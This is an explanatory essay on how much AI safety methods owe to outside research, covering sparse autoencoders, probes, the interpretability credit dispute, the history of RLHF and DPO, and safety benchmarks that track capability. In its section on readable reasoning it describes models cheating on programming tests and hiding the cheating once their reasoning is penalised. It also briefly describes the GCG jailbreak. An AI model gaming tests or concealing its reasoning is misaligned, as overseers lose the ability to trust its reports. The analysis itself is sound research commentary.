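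To check that the features were real, the team trained a second model from a different random start and looked for matching features. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The surprising features included three that responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. One of the three responded to base64 that decodes to ordinary text.

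A second group, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), independently reached the same method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In the paper, they thank the Long Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and MATS, which all support AI safety work. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and published the results on its Transformer Circuits Thread.

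The equation came from outside AI safety, and the safety teams supplied the application, the scale and most of the tests. This is hard to turn into a relevance weight because most of the research on sparse coding since 1996 dealt with images, sound and brains, and the safety teams would have lost little if much of it had never existed. They needed only a few central results, which were in textbooks by the time anyone wanted to use them on a language model.

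### Probes and causal interventions

In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal attached simple linear classifiers, called linear probes, to each layer of an image network to see how the categories gradually become easier to tell apart. Around the same time, language researchers began to use probes to find out what networks learn about grammar. They fed sentences to a network, recorded the activity in one layer, and trained a small classifier to predict, say, whether the subject of the sentence was plural. If the classifier did well on new sentences, the layer contained that information.

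Probe results were easy to misread. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that, without proper experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, presumably because the probe learned the task itself. Language researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes, but a layer may still contain information that the network never uses.

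To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it. In 2020 Jesse Vig, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues did this to study gender bias, using a technique from statistics called causal mediation analysis. They gave a language model a sentence about a nurse and measured how strongly it preferred "she" to "he" as the next pronoun. They then replaced "nurse" with "man", recorded one neuron's activity, and inserted that activity into the model as it processed the original sentence. If the preference for "she" weakened, some of the bias passed through that neuron.

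Safety researchers call the procedure activation patching, and it's one of their standard tools. Neel Nanda, who wrote a popular guide to the field, credited it to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Vig's group and one by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

Probes also moved from mainstream machine learning into safety research. Safety researchers have used them to look for a direction in a model's activity that separates true statements from false ones. Adding such a direction to the activity can also change the model's behaviour, a technique called steering. A precursor to steering was word2vec, a 2013 method from Google that represented words as vectors people could add and subtract. The usual example is that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In 2024, Andy Arditi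 and colleagues used directions in this way to study how chatbots refuse requests.

### The dispute over credit

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image networks at OpenAI. The leading method for images was then the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to have mattered for a decision. Olah wanted a name for a different approach, working out the computation itself from the network's neurons and weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this was new in computer vision. But when Olah and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where people had spent five years studying probes, attention patterns and single neurons, and had held their own well-attended workshop since 2018.

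Both authors belong to that older community, and they attribute the split more to culture than to method. The newcomers often came from outside language research or outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that language models might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, and some argued against publishing at all because it might speed up dangerous AI. Many researchers in the older community did not know the new one existed.

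When the newcomers began submitting papers to academic conferences, established researchers complained that they overlooked earlier work. Belinkov, whose own work on causal mediation was part of the overlooked literature, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of research, including better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, reports the newcomers' reply that their detailed explanations offered deeper insight into how models behave.

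The newcomers can reasonably claim some originality. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look back at previous words. Anthropic's work on induction heads explained how two heads work together. Given the sequence ABABA, one helps find earlier occurrences of A and the other attends to what came next, so the model predicts B. Saphra and Wiegreffe count this as a real advance. Their evidence that the newcomers reinvented earlier work is mostly social media posts. The dates showing who developed activation patching first are much firmer evidence.

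Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four current uses of "mechanistic": for research that identifies causal mechanisms, for any research on a model's internals, for anything from the newer community, and for interpretability as a whole. The broadest use has spread because students and funders like the word, and charities concerned with AI risk have given millions of dollars in grants for research described this way. If safety effort is measured by this label, it will therefore appear to grow whenever a language researcher renames an existing project.

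The dispute also matters for estimating how much outside work helped. If a safety researcher reinvents the probe without reading the older papers, those papers saved the researcher no time. Reinvention is therefore poor evidence of a spillover, though it is good evidence that outsiders can produce the same tools. The sparse autoencoder is different because Bricken and colleagues built on earlier mathematics and acknowledged it.

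### What citations can measure

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the influence of interpretability research, though on language processing instead of safety. They collected every paper from the field's two main conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023, plus the papers that these cited or that cited them, for a total of 185,384. A classifier assigned the added papers to subfields. It was right about whether a paper belonged to interpretability 78% of the time on one test set and 88% on another. They defined interpretability broadly, including any paper that mainly aims at a deeper understanding of language systems.

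A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper, where 50% would mean no difference. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, but the share was similar for other subfields. Mosbach and colleagues also looked at 456 papers outside interpretability that the search engine Semantic Scholar had automatically labelled as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of them proposed new methods.

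Interpretability had less influence on the most successful research. Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the subfield, 22 were strongly influenced by at least one interpretability paper and 28 were not. Many of those 28 still cited interpretability findings, so a citation alone is weak evidence that one paper helped another.

The team also surveyed 138 people in language processing, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability:

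| Effect of interpretability research on the respondent's work | Works on interpretability | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their picture of what models can do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps to explain their results | 64% | 59% |

Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. They may know its weaknesses better, or they may be judging the average paper while outsiders remember only the famous ones. Almost a third of respondents considered interpretability unimportant for engineering large language models. The respondents were volunteers, and 41% were doctoral students.

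None of this measures how much safety papers draw on outside work. The study left out forum posts and company blogs, where much of the safety literature on interpretability appeared, and it tracked influence on language processing as a whole. A study of safety would need to start with a set of safety papers, trace their references to papers written for other reasons, and judge which of those references the research depended on. Leech expected in 2020 that a systematic study would be "a big undertaking". Such a study would also miss tools so familiar that nobody cites their inventors, and it would credit outsiders for references that a reviewer requested after the work was done.

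### Explanations that failed their tests

A sceptic can accept these borrowings and still argue that most academic work on explaining AI was useless for safety. Saliency maps are the best example, because they dominated the field for years. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested them by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. A map that explains what a network has learned should change completely when that learning is erased. Some methods passed, but others, including popular ones, kept producing nearly the same map, which mostly outlined the edges in the image.

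In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal of the University of North Carolina tested whether explanations of a model's decisions helped people predict what the model would do next. They tested five kinds of explanation, on text and on tables of data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases. One was LIME, a widely used method, on tables. The other was a method of their own, in a test where participants predicted how the model would react to a changed input. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

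These results justify a low relevance weight for much of the explainability literature, which makes up a large part of any broad count of safety papers. But they don't show that safety researchers' own tools are better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can, like saliency maps, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity, because they had not corrected for making thousands of comparisons.

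Sparse autoencoders still have some value, since some of the features they find in trained models clearly reflect learning. But a random network also passes on some of the structure of its input, so readable features are weak evidence of what a model has learned until someone has compared them with a random baseline. The habit of making that comparison came from academic research, which produced explanations that often failed as well as the tests that exposed the failures. Safety researchers can use those tests even if they don't use saliency maps.

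Academic researchers also continue to produce competing tools. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026), presented at ACL, uses another form of matrix factorisation to find groups of neurons that act together. On three families of language model, its features steered model behaviour better than those of sparse autoencoders.

### The return to neurons

By late 2026 several groups were arguing that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that explanations built from neurons could be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) went further and argued that superposition had been the wrong diagnosis. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had worked with Olah at OpenAI on the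 original evidence for superposition.

Cammarata's evidence includes an experiment on Inception v1, the image network in which the two had found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. The people who first studied the network could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but added other researchers' later design improvements, which help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

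Those improvements may be the clearest example of spillover in this history. Their inventors were trying to make networks learn better and accidentally made them easier to understand. A count of safety papers would leave out this work, as would even a broad count that included all explainability research.

From preliminary audits of one open language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. When Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, indicating that the rater couldn't suggest any meaning for it. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and tools differ, and Cammarata says the 90% depends on what counts as a single job.

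Two more studies in November gave the argument firmer support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a model's specialised sub-networks, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which was part of an Anthropic fellowship, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

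Others remain unconvinced. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them. That number rose about twentyfold between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, so there would be far more neurons to read even if each one were readable.

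If Cammarata is right, some of the work on sparse autoencoders since 2023 tried to untangle networks that were not tangled, and the mathematics borrowed from neuroscience was partly unnecessary. The study of single neurons, which Tigges and colleagues trace to image research from 2012, would then be the more useful contribution from earlier research. The practical gain for safety is modest so far. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a mainstream technique.

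It is hard to decide whether to count Goodfire as part of the AI safety effort. The company sells interpretability to businesses that use language models and to customers in the life sciences. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, covers both the company's work on a DNA model with the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, and Ho's argument that interpretability will be critical as AI grows more powerful. In 2024 Goodfire also released an interface for steering an open language model with sparse autoencoders. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the company had retired the interface by February 2026. Including all of Goodfire's staff in a safety headcount would count DNA research as AI safety, but excluding the company would leave out Cammarata.

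## Did the main methods for training safer models come from safety research or from elsewhere?

Safety teams took the sparse autoencoder from neuroscience and adapted it. Statisticians, roboticists and researchers who built game-playing programs supplied most of the parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method for making a language model behave as people want. People worried about AI risk then combined those parts and made them work on large models, and OpenAI used the result in ChatGPT. Some people in AI safety consider RLHF one of the field's most useful achievements, while others think it mainly sped up commercial AI.

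### From choices to scores

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward is a number, so somebody normally has to write a formula for it. That is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a robot that scrambles eggs. Even when people can't write the formula, they can often tell which of two attempts is better.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that converts such choices into scores. If attempts A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

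P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

RLHF uses this formula to train a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict the scores. Developers collect many pairs of attempts, ask people to choose, and adjust the network to reduce the average of

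loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

If the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first answer and 1.31 if they choose the second, in which case training corrects the scores 2.7 times as strongly. Once the reward model predicts people's choices well, developers use its scores as the reward for training the AI system.

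### Teaching machines by approval

Academics were training machines on human judgements years before any large AI company did. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people teach a program to play Tetris by signalling approval or disapproval as it played. By its third game the program cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without human feedback.

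Knox and Stone explained in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that the program built a model of the trainer, predicted how much approval each possible action would get, and took the action with the highest prediction. It did not treat each signal as a reward to add up. It could ignore long-term consequences because an attentive trainer had already considered them.

Knox and Stone wanted people without programming skills to be able to teach machines, and they wanted machines to make fewer damaging mistakes while learning. One of their examples was a self-driving car, which shouldn't learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. This is an ordinary engineering concern about safety, and they did not discuss AI systems that might escape human control.

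Other academics replaced approval signals with comparisons. Fürnkranz and colleagues set out a formal framework for this in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). By 2017 the area was large enough for Wirth, Akrour and colleagues to review it in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They wrote that the usual motive for this capabilities research was that designing a good reward function takes a lot of knowledge about the task.

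### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, brought the approach to deep neural networks. The paper gave both a practical and a safety reason for the work. Learning from human choices would let reinforcement learning handle many more tasks, and it would help address the concern that an AI system might pursue an objective that differs from what people value.

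Their method ran three processes at once. The system practised a task, trying to earn the reward that the reward model predicted. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. The reward model learned from those picks using the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusted to assume that people choose at random 10% of the time.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, systems trained with 700 human choices nearly matched those that received the true reward. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each. Human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert, the system never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed, from 900 choices collected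 in under an hour.

One test produced the kind of failure that worries safety researchers. When the team collected all the choices at the beginning instead of throughout training, the reward model captured only part of what mattered. A system playing Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

The practical achievement was making human feedback cheap. About 5,000 human choices took five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

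Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two earlier papers by Riad Akrour and others, which had covered far simpler tasks. They showed people short clips instead of whole attempts, and so gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as the earlier papers with less than ten times the human effort.

Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* includes TAMER and active reward learning, a 2014 method that selects the most informative questions to ask people. Christiano's team used a similar selection rule, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random. Being a precursor to a successful method is therefore weak evidence that a paper contributed much to it.

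### A general-purpose optimiser

A month later, other researchers at OpenAI published the algorithm that RLHF came to rely on. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted a reinforcement learning method that was simple, reliable and data-efficient. They tested it on robots and games and mentioned no safety aim.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) addresses the problem that one overlarge update can ruin what a system has learned. Let q be the probability of an action after an update divided by its probability before, and let A be the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

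min(qA, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any q below 0.8 with 0.8 and any q above 1.2 with 1.2. If an action turned out well, making it up to 20% more likely improves the total, but going further adds nothing. The system therefore has no incentive to change its behaviour drastically on the strength of one batch of experience.

On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO with clipping scored 0.82 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without clipping, it scored −0.39. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, still presents PPO as a general method for games and robotics.

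PPO was useful to RLHF but probably not essential. Christiano and colleagues had used two older algorithms instead. One of them, trust region policy optimisation, limits the size of each update, as PPO does.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's safety researchers next applied the method to language, first to continue text in a given style and then to write summaries. They drew on earlier academic research that used human feedback to improve translation and dialogue. Their work led to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

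About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The training had three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, which came from the contractors themselves and from OpenAI's customers.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from every pair in each ranking. (Nine answers give 36 pairs.)
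3. PPO trained the language model to earn high scores from the reward model on another 31,000 prompts.

In the third stage, training also penalized the model for drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors. Without this penalty, a model can learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. PPO training for the largest model used about 1.6% as much computation as GPT-3's initial training.

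The gains in safety were smaller. On tasks where the answer should rely only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. It did not improve significantly on tests of bias. These results are partly due to Ouyang and colleagues prioritising helpfulness during training and leaving the question of when to refuse for later.

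The motives behind "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, were mixed but leaned towards safety. OpenAI's alignment team did most of the work. The paper presents it as a step towards methods that would also work on future systems, and treats RLHF as a building block for controlling AI that surpasses people. It also argues that, for the tasks of OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

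### Back to academia

In 2023 a Stanford University group found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the goal that RLHF already had, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The model that best achieves this gives answer y the probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

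where p₀ is the original model's probability, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Developers can therefore replace the reward with β ln(p/p₀) and train the language model directly on people's choices.

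Before training, p equals p₀ for both answers, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If β = 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the difference in reward is 0.14 and the predicted chance rises to 53%. To reach 73%, the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one would have to grow about 22,000-fold. Because the probability of a 200-word answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, making each word about 5% more likely would be enough.

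In a test of summarising forum posts, GPT-4 rated the new method's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges comparing the two methods directly preferred the new one 58% of the time. The test was small in scale, using models with at most 6 billion parameters.

Rafailov and colleagues mostly stressed that their method was simpler, more stable and needed less computation, although they also mentioned safety as a reason to control models' behaviour. None of the funders they thanked specialises in AI safety, so a count based on employers and funders would probably leave their paper out. But they relied on human preference data that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected and released, including 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. Academics had therefore used the results of safety work to develop a better tool.

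| Step | Who did it | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model, 1952 | Statisticians | Neither safety nor AI capabilities |
| TAMER, 2008–2009 | University of Texas at Austin | Capabilities |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | Mostly academics | Capabilities |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Mixed |
| PPO, 2017 | OpenAI | Capabilities |
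| InstructGPT, 2022 | Mostly OpenAI's alignment team | Mixed, leaning towards safety |
| Direct preference optimisation, 2023 | Stanford | Mixed, leaning towards capabilities |

As of 2026, learning from human choices is one part of a longer training process. Developers usually train a model first on examples of good answers and then on preferences, using either reinforcement learning or a direct method. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the direct method as much easier to implement. AI models now make many of the comparisons between answers by applying written principles. Developers also reward models for solving mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check, so these rewards don't depend on anyone's preferences.

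### Did RLHF speed up dangerous AI?

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He recalled that most machine learning researchers before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in the deeper flaws of doing so, such as systems that learn to look good to their judges. He argued that a working version would give people a reason to study those flaws. The same ingredients are also needed for more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

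Critics responded that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI. One commenter wrote that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano attributed the success mainly to a convenient chat interface and to progress in the underlying models that the public hadn't noticed. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

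The commenters relied on two comparisons, and neither was conclusive. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a successor trained with PPO. Christiano thought the successor was only modestly better, but the two may also have differed in their other training data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was supposedly trained without RLHF and behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unviable. The claim that it lacked RLHF was an outsider's guess, and others replied that Microsoft might simply have trained it poorly.

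The InstructGPT results give the critics some support. Ouyang and colleagues found that training GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' answers made it much better, and that PPO then improved it substantially more. A method that made a model more attractive than one 100 times its size must have had commercial value. But those results don't show how long companies would have taken to find the method without safety researchers. Since academics had already published the basic approach and companies had strong reasons to want obedient models, the delay would probably have been a few years at most.

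One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. That seems right, but it also applies to the commercial effects, so nobody can excuse those as inevitable and still take full credit for the safety benefits. The comparison has to be between getting a safety method a few years early and getting more powerful AI some weeks early.

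Christiano guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic put ChatGPT's effect closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are informal, and only part of either effect would be due to RLHF.

### What acceleration does to the effort stock

The effort stock in the earlier formulas only goes up when somebody does useful work. RLHF shows why this can mislead. Suppose a project adds a person-years to the stock but makes dangerous AI arrive t years sooner. If R safety researchers would have been working during that time, the stock at the moment it matters changes by

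a − Rt

With the 620 technical researchers on the 2025 list, each week of acceleration loses about 12 person-years of work. Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT is then a loss of 12 to 48 person-years, and the critic's is 95 to 190. RLHF could plausibly have been worth more than 48 person-years of direct effort, because so much later research builds on it. It is less likely to have made up for the loss the critic estimates, which would be greater if the field is larger when dangerous systems arrive. With 5,000 researchers, each week of acceleration would lose about 96 person-years.

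This calculation may overstate the loss. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. If he is right, and those systems arrive earlier, much of that work also happens earlier instead of being lost. ChatGPT probably also drew people into safety research who would otherwise have done something else.

The same problem affects outside work. A relevance weight of 1% measures how much a capabilities paper helps safety, but not whether it also shortens the time available, so a paper can have a positive weight and still leave the world less safe. It is therefore better to use the stock to measure only useful work and to estimate acceleration separately.

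Avoiding every method that makes AI more useful would not solve this. Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when developers make it safer, and warn that companies may not adopt a method with a high tax. InstructGPT lost some performance on standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. Companies adopted RLHF readily because it made their products better, which is also why critics blame it for speeding up AI development.

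### Reasoning that people can read

Capabilities research can also benefit safety by accident. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that large language models solve more arithmetic problems when worked examples in the prompt lead them to write out intermediate steps. Companies later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. The purpose in both cases was to improve the models' answers.

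People can also inspect the written steps. A model that plans to cheat on a programming test by altering the test may write down that plan first, and a person or another AI model can catch it. Safety researchers did not have to invent this, and it would appear in the effort stock, if at all, as a tiny fraction of a large body of capabilities research.

But the original purpose doesn't require the written reasoning to be honest. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a test by cheating and 0.6 on average for an honest attempt. If its developer deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, a model that cheats openly gets 0.5, less than the average for an honest attempt. A model that cheats without mentioning it still gets 1, so a penalty meant to discourage cheating leaves concealed cheating with the highest score.

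*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly less often, but more often took them without mentioning them. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Accidental benefits like readable reasoning can lose most of their value suddenly, through a single change to the training process or a new kind of model that reasons without writing anything down. The perpetual inventory rule instead assumes a steady decline of 15% a year. Readable reasoning came from capabilities research and required no direct safety effort, but such effort is now needed to check that it still reflects what models do and to persuade developers not to damage it.

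### Credit for a joint result

Suppose RLHF needed both the academics' preference learning and the safety teams' work to apply it to large models, so that InstructGPT would not have existed if either had been missing. Crediting each group with what would have been lost without it then gives each group full credit for InstructGPT, and adding up their contributions counts the same achievement twice.

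The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory, avoids this by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two essential contributions together produce a result worth 90 and PPO raises it to 100. PPO then gets about 3 points and each of the other two gets about 48. This illustrates why a replaceable component deserves little credit even if every later project used it.

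As with sparse coding, credit in this sense has almost nothing to do with how many people worked in a field. Thousands of people worked on reinforcement learning before 2017, but Christiano's team needed the results of perhaps a few dozen of them.

For someone deciding whether to join AI safety now, who will do the next piece of work matters more than who deserves credit for RLHF. People outside the field made preference training cheaper because anyone building a chatbot would want that. They have much less reason to find out whether a model that is rated highly by its judges is deceiving them, especially if the answer would make a product harder to sell.

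## Do better benchmark scores from general progress count as safety progress?

Companies often publish safety scores when they release a new AI model, and the scores often improve from one model to the next. If a larger model gives fewer false answers only because it is larger, the engineers who enlarged it have apparently improved safety, and their work might belong in the effort stock. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely follow general capability.

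### Where safety tests came from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Computer vision researchers competed for years on ImageNet, where the task is to label photographs. Language researchers built their own benchmarks and later wrote harnesses, which are programs that run many models through many benchmarks in the same way. One harness, HELM, covers 142 models and 51 benchmarks, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026).

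Adversarial testing, which looks for inputs that make a model fail, also draws heavily on image research. In 2013 researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture's pixels could make a network mislabel it. Later attacks found such changes automatically by calculating which ones would affect the network's output most. GCG, an attack on chatbots, searches for a string of text that gets a chatbot to answer harmful requests. Ren and colleagues describe it as the direct counterpart of a standard attack on image classifiers.

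Dedicated safety groups used these methods to study questions that mattered less to product developers. METR measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The UK AI Security Institute published Inspect, a free harness, in 2024. Its staff also helped build AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Both groups have tested some models before release, which academics can rarely do.

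### The correlation test

It is hard to separate safety from capability by argument alone. A more capable model makes fewer random mistakes, but it can do more damage if somebody misuses it. Ren and colleagues therefore measured the connection:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
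2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of these benchmarks along which the models differed most. This sum is a model's capabilities score. It captured 71% of the variation among the chat models.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other.
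4. They compared the safety rankings with training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training each model, in the same way. Where developers had not published this amount, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (words or pieces of words). For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

Here is the calculation for five invented models:

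| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.75 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 35 | 50 | −0.75 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 45 | −0.50 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 0.75 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 2.25 | 75 | 60 |

The method weights the two capability benchmarks equally because there are only two and they rise together. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 1.77 above average in knowledge, so its capabilities score is (1.41 + 1.77)/√2, or 2.25.

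Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the truthfulness quiz, only B and C swap places. That makes Σd² equal to 2 and the correlation 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² is 22 and the correlation is −0.1. The quiz therefore ranks these models much as another capability test would, while jailbreak resistance has almost nothing to do with capability.

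Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

### Capability in disguise

The strongest models in the study included Llama-3 70B, so its results describe systems far weaker than today's. The correlations for chat models were:

| Area | Benchmark | With capabilities | With compute |
|---|---|---|---|
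| Human preferences | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Ethical knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Ethical behaviour | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −0.50 | −0.32 |
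| Ethical behaviour | Sycophancy (repeating the user's view) | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous (stereotypes) | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval (loans, transplants and other decisions) | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Robustness | ANLI (questions that fooled older models) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Robustness | GCG | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP, biology | −0.88 | −0.91 |

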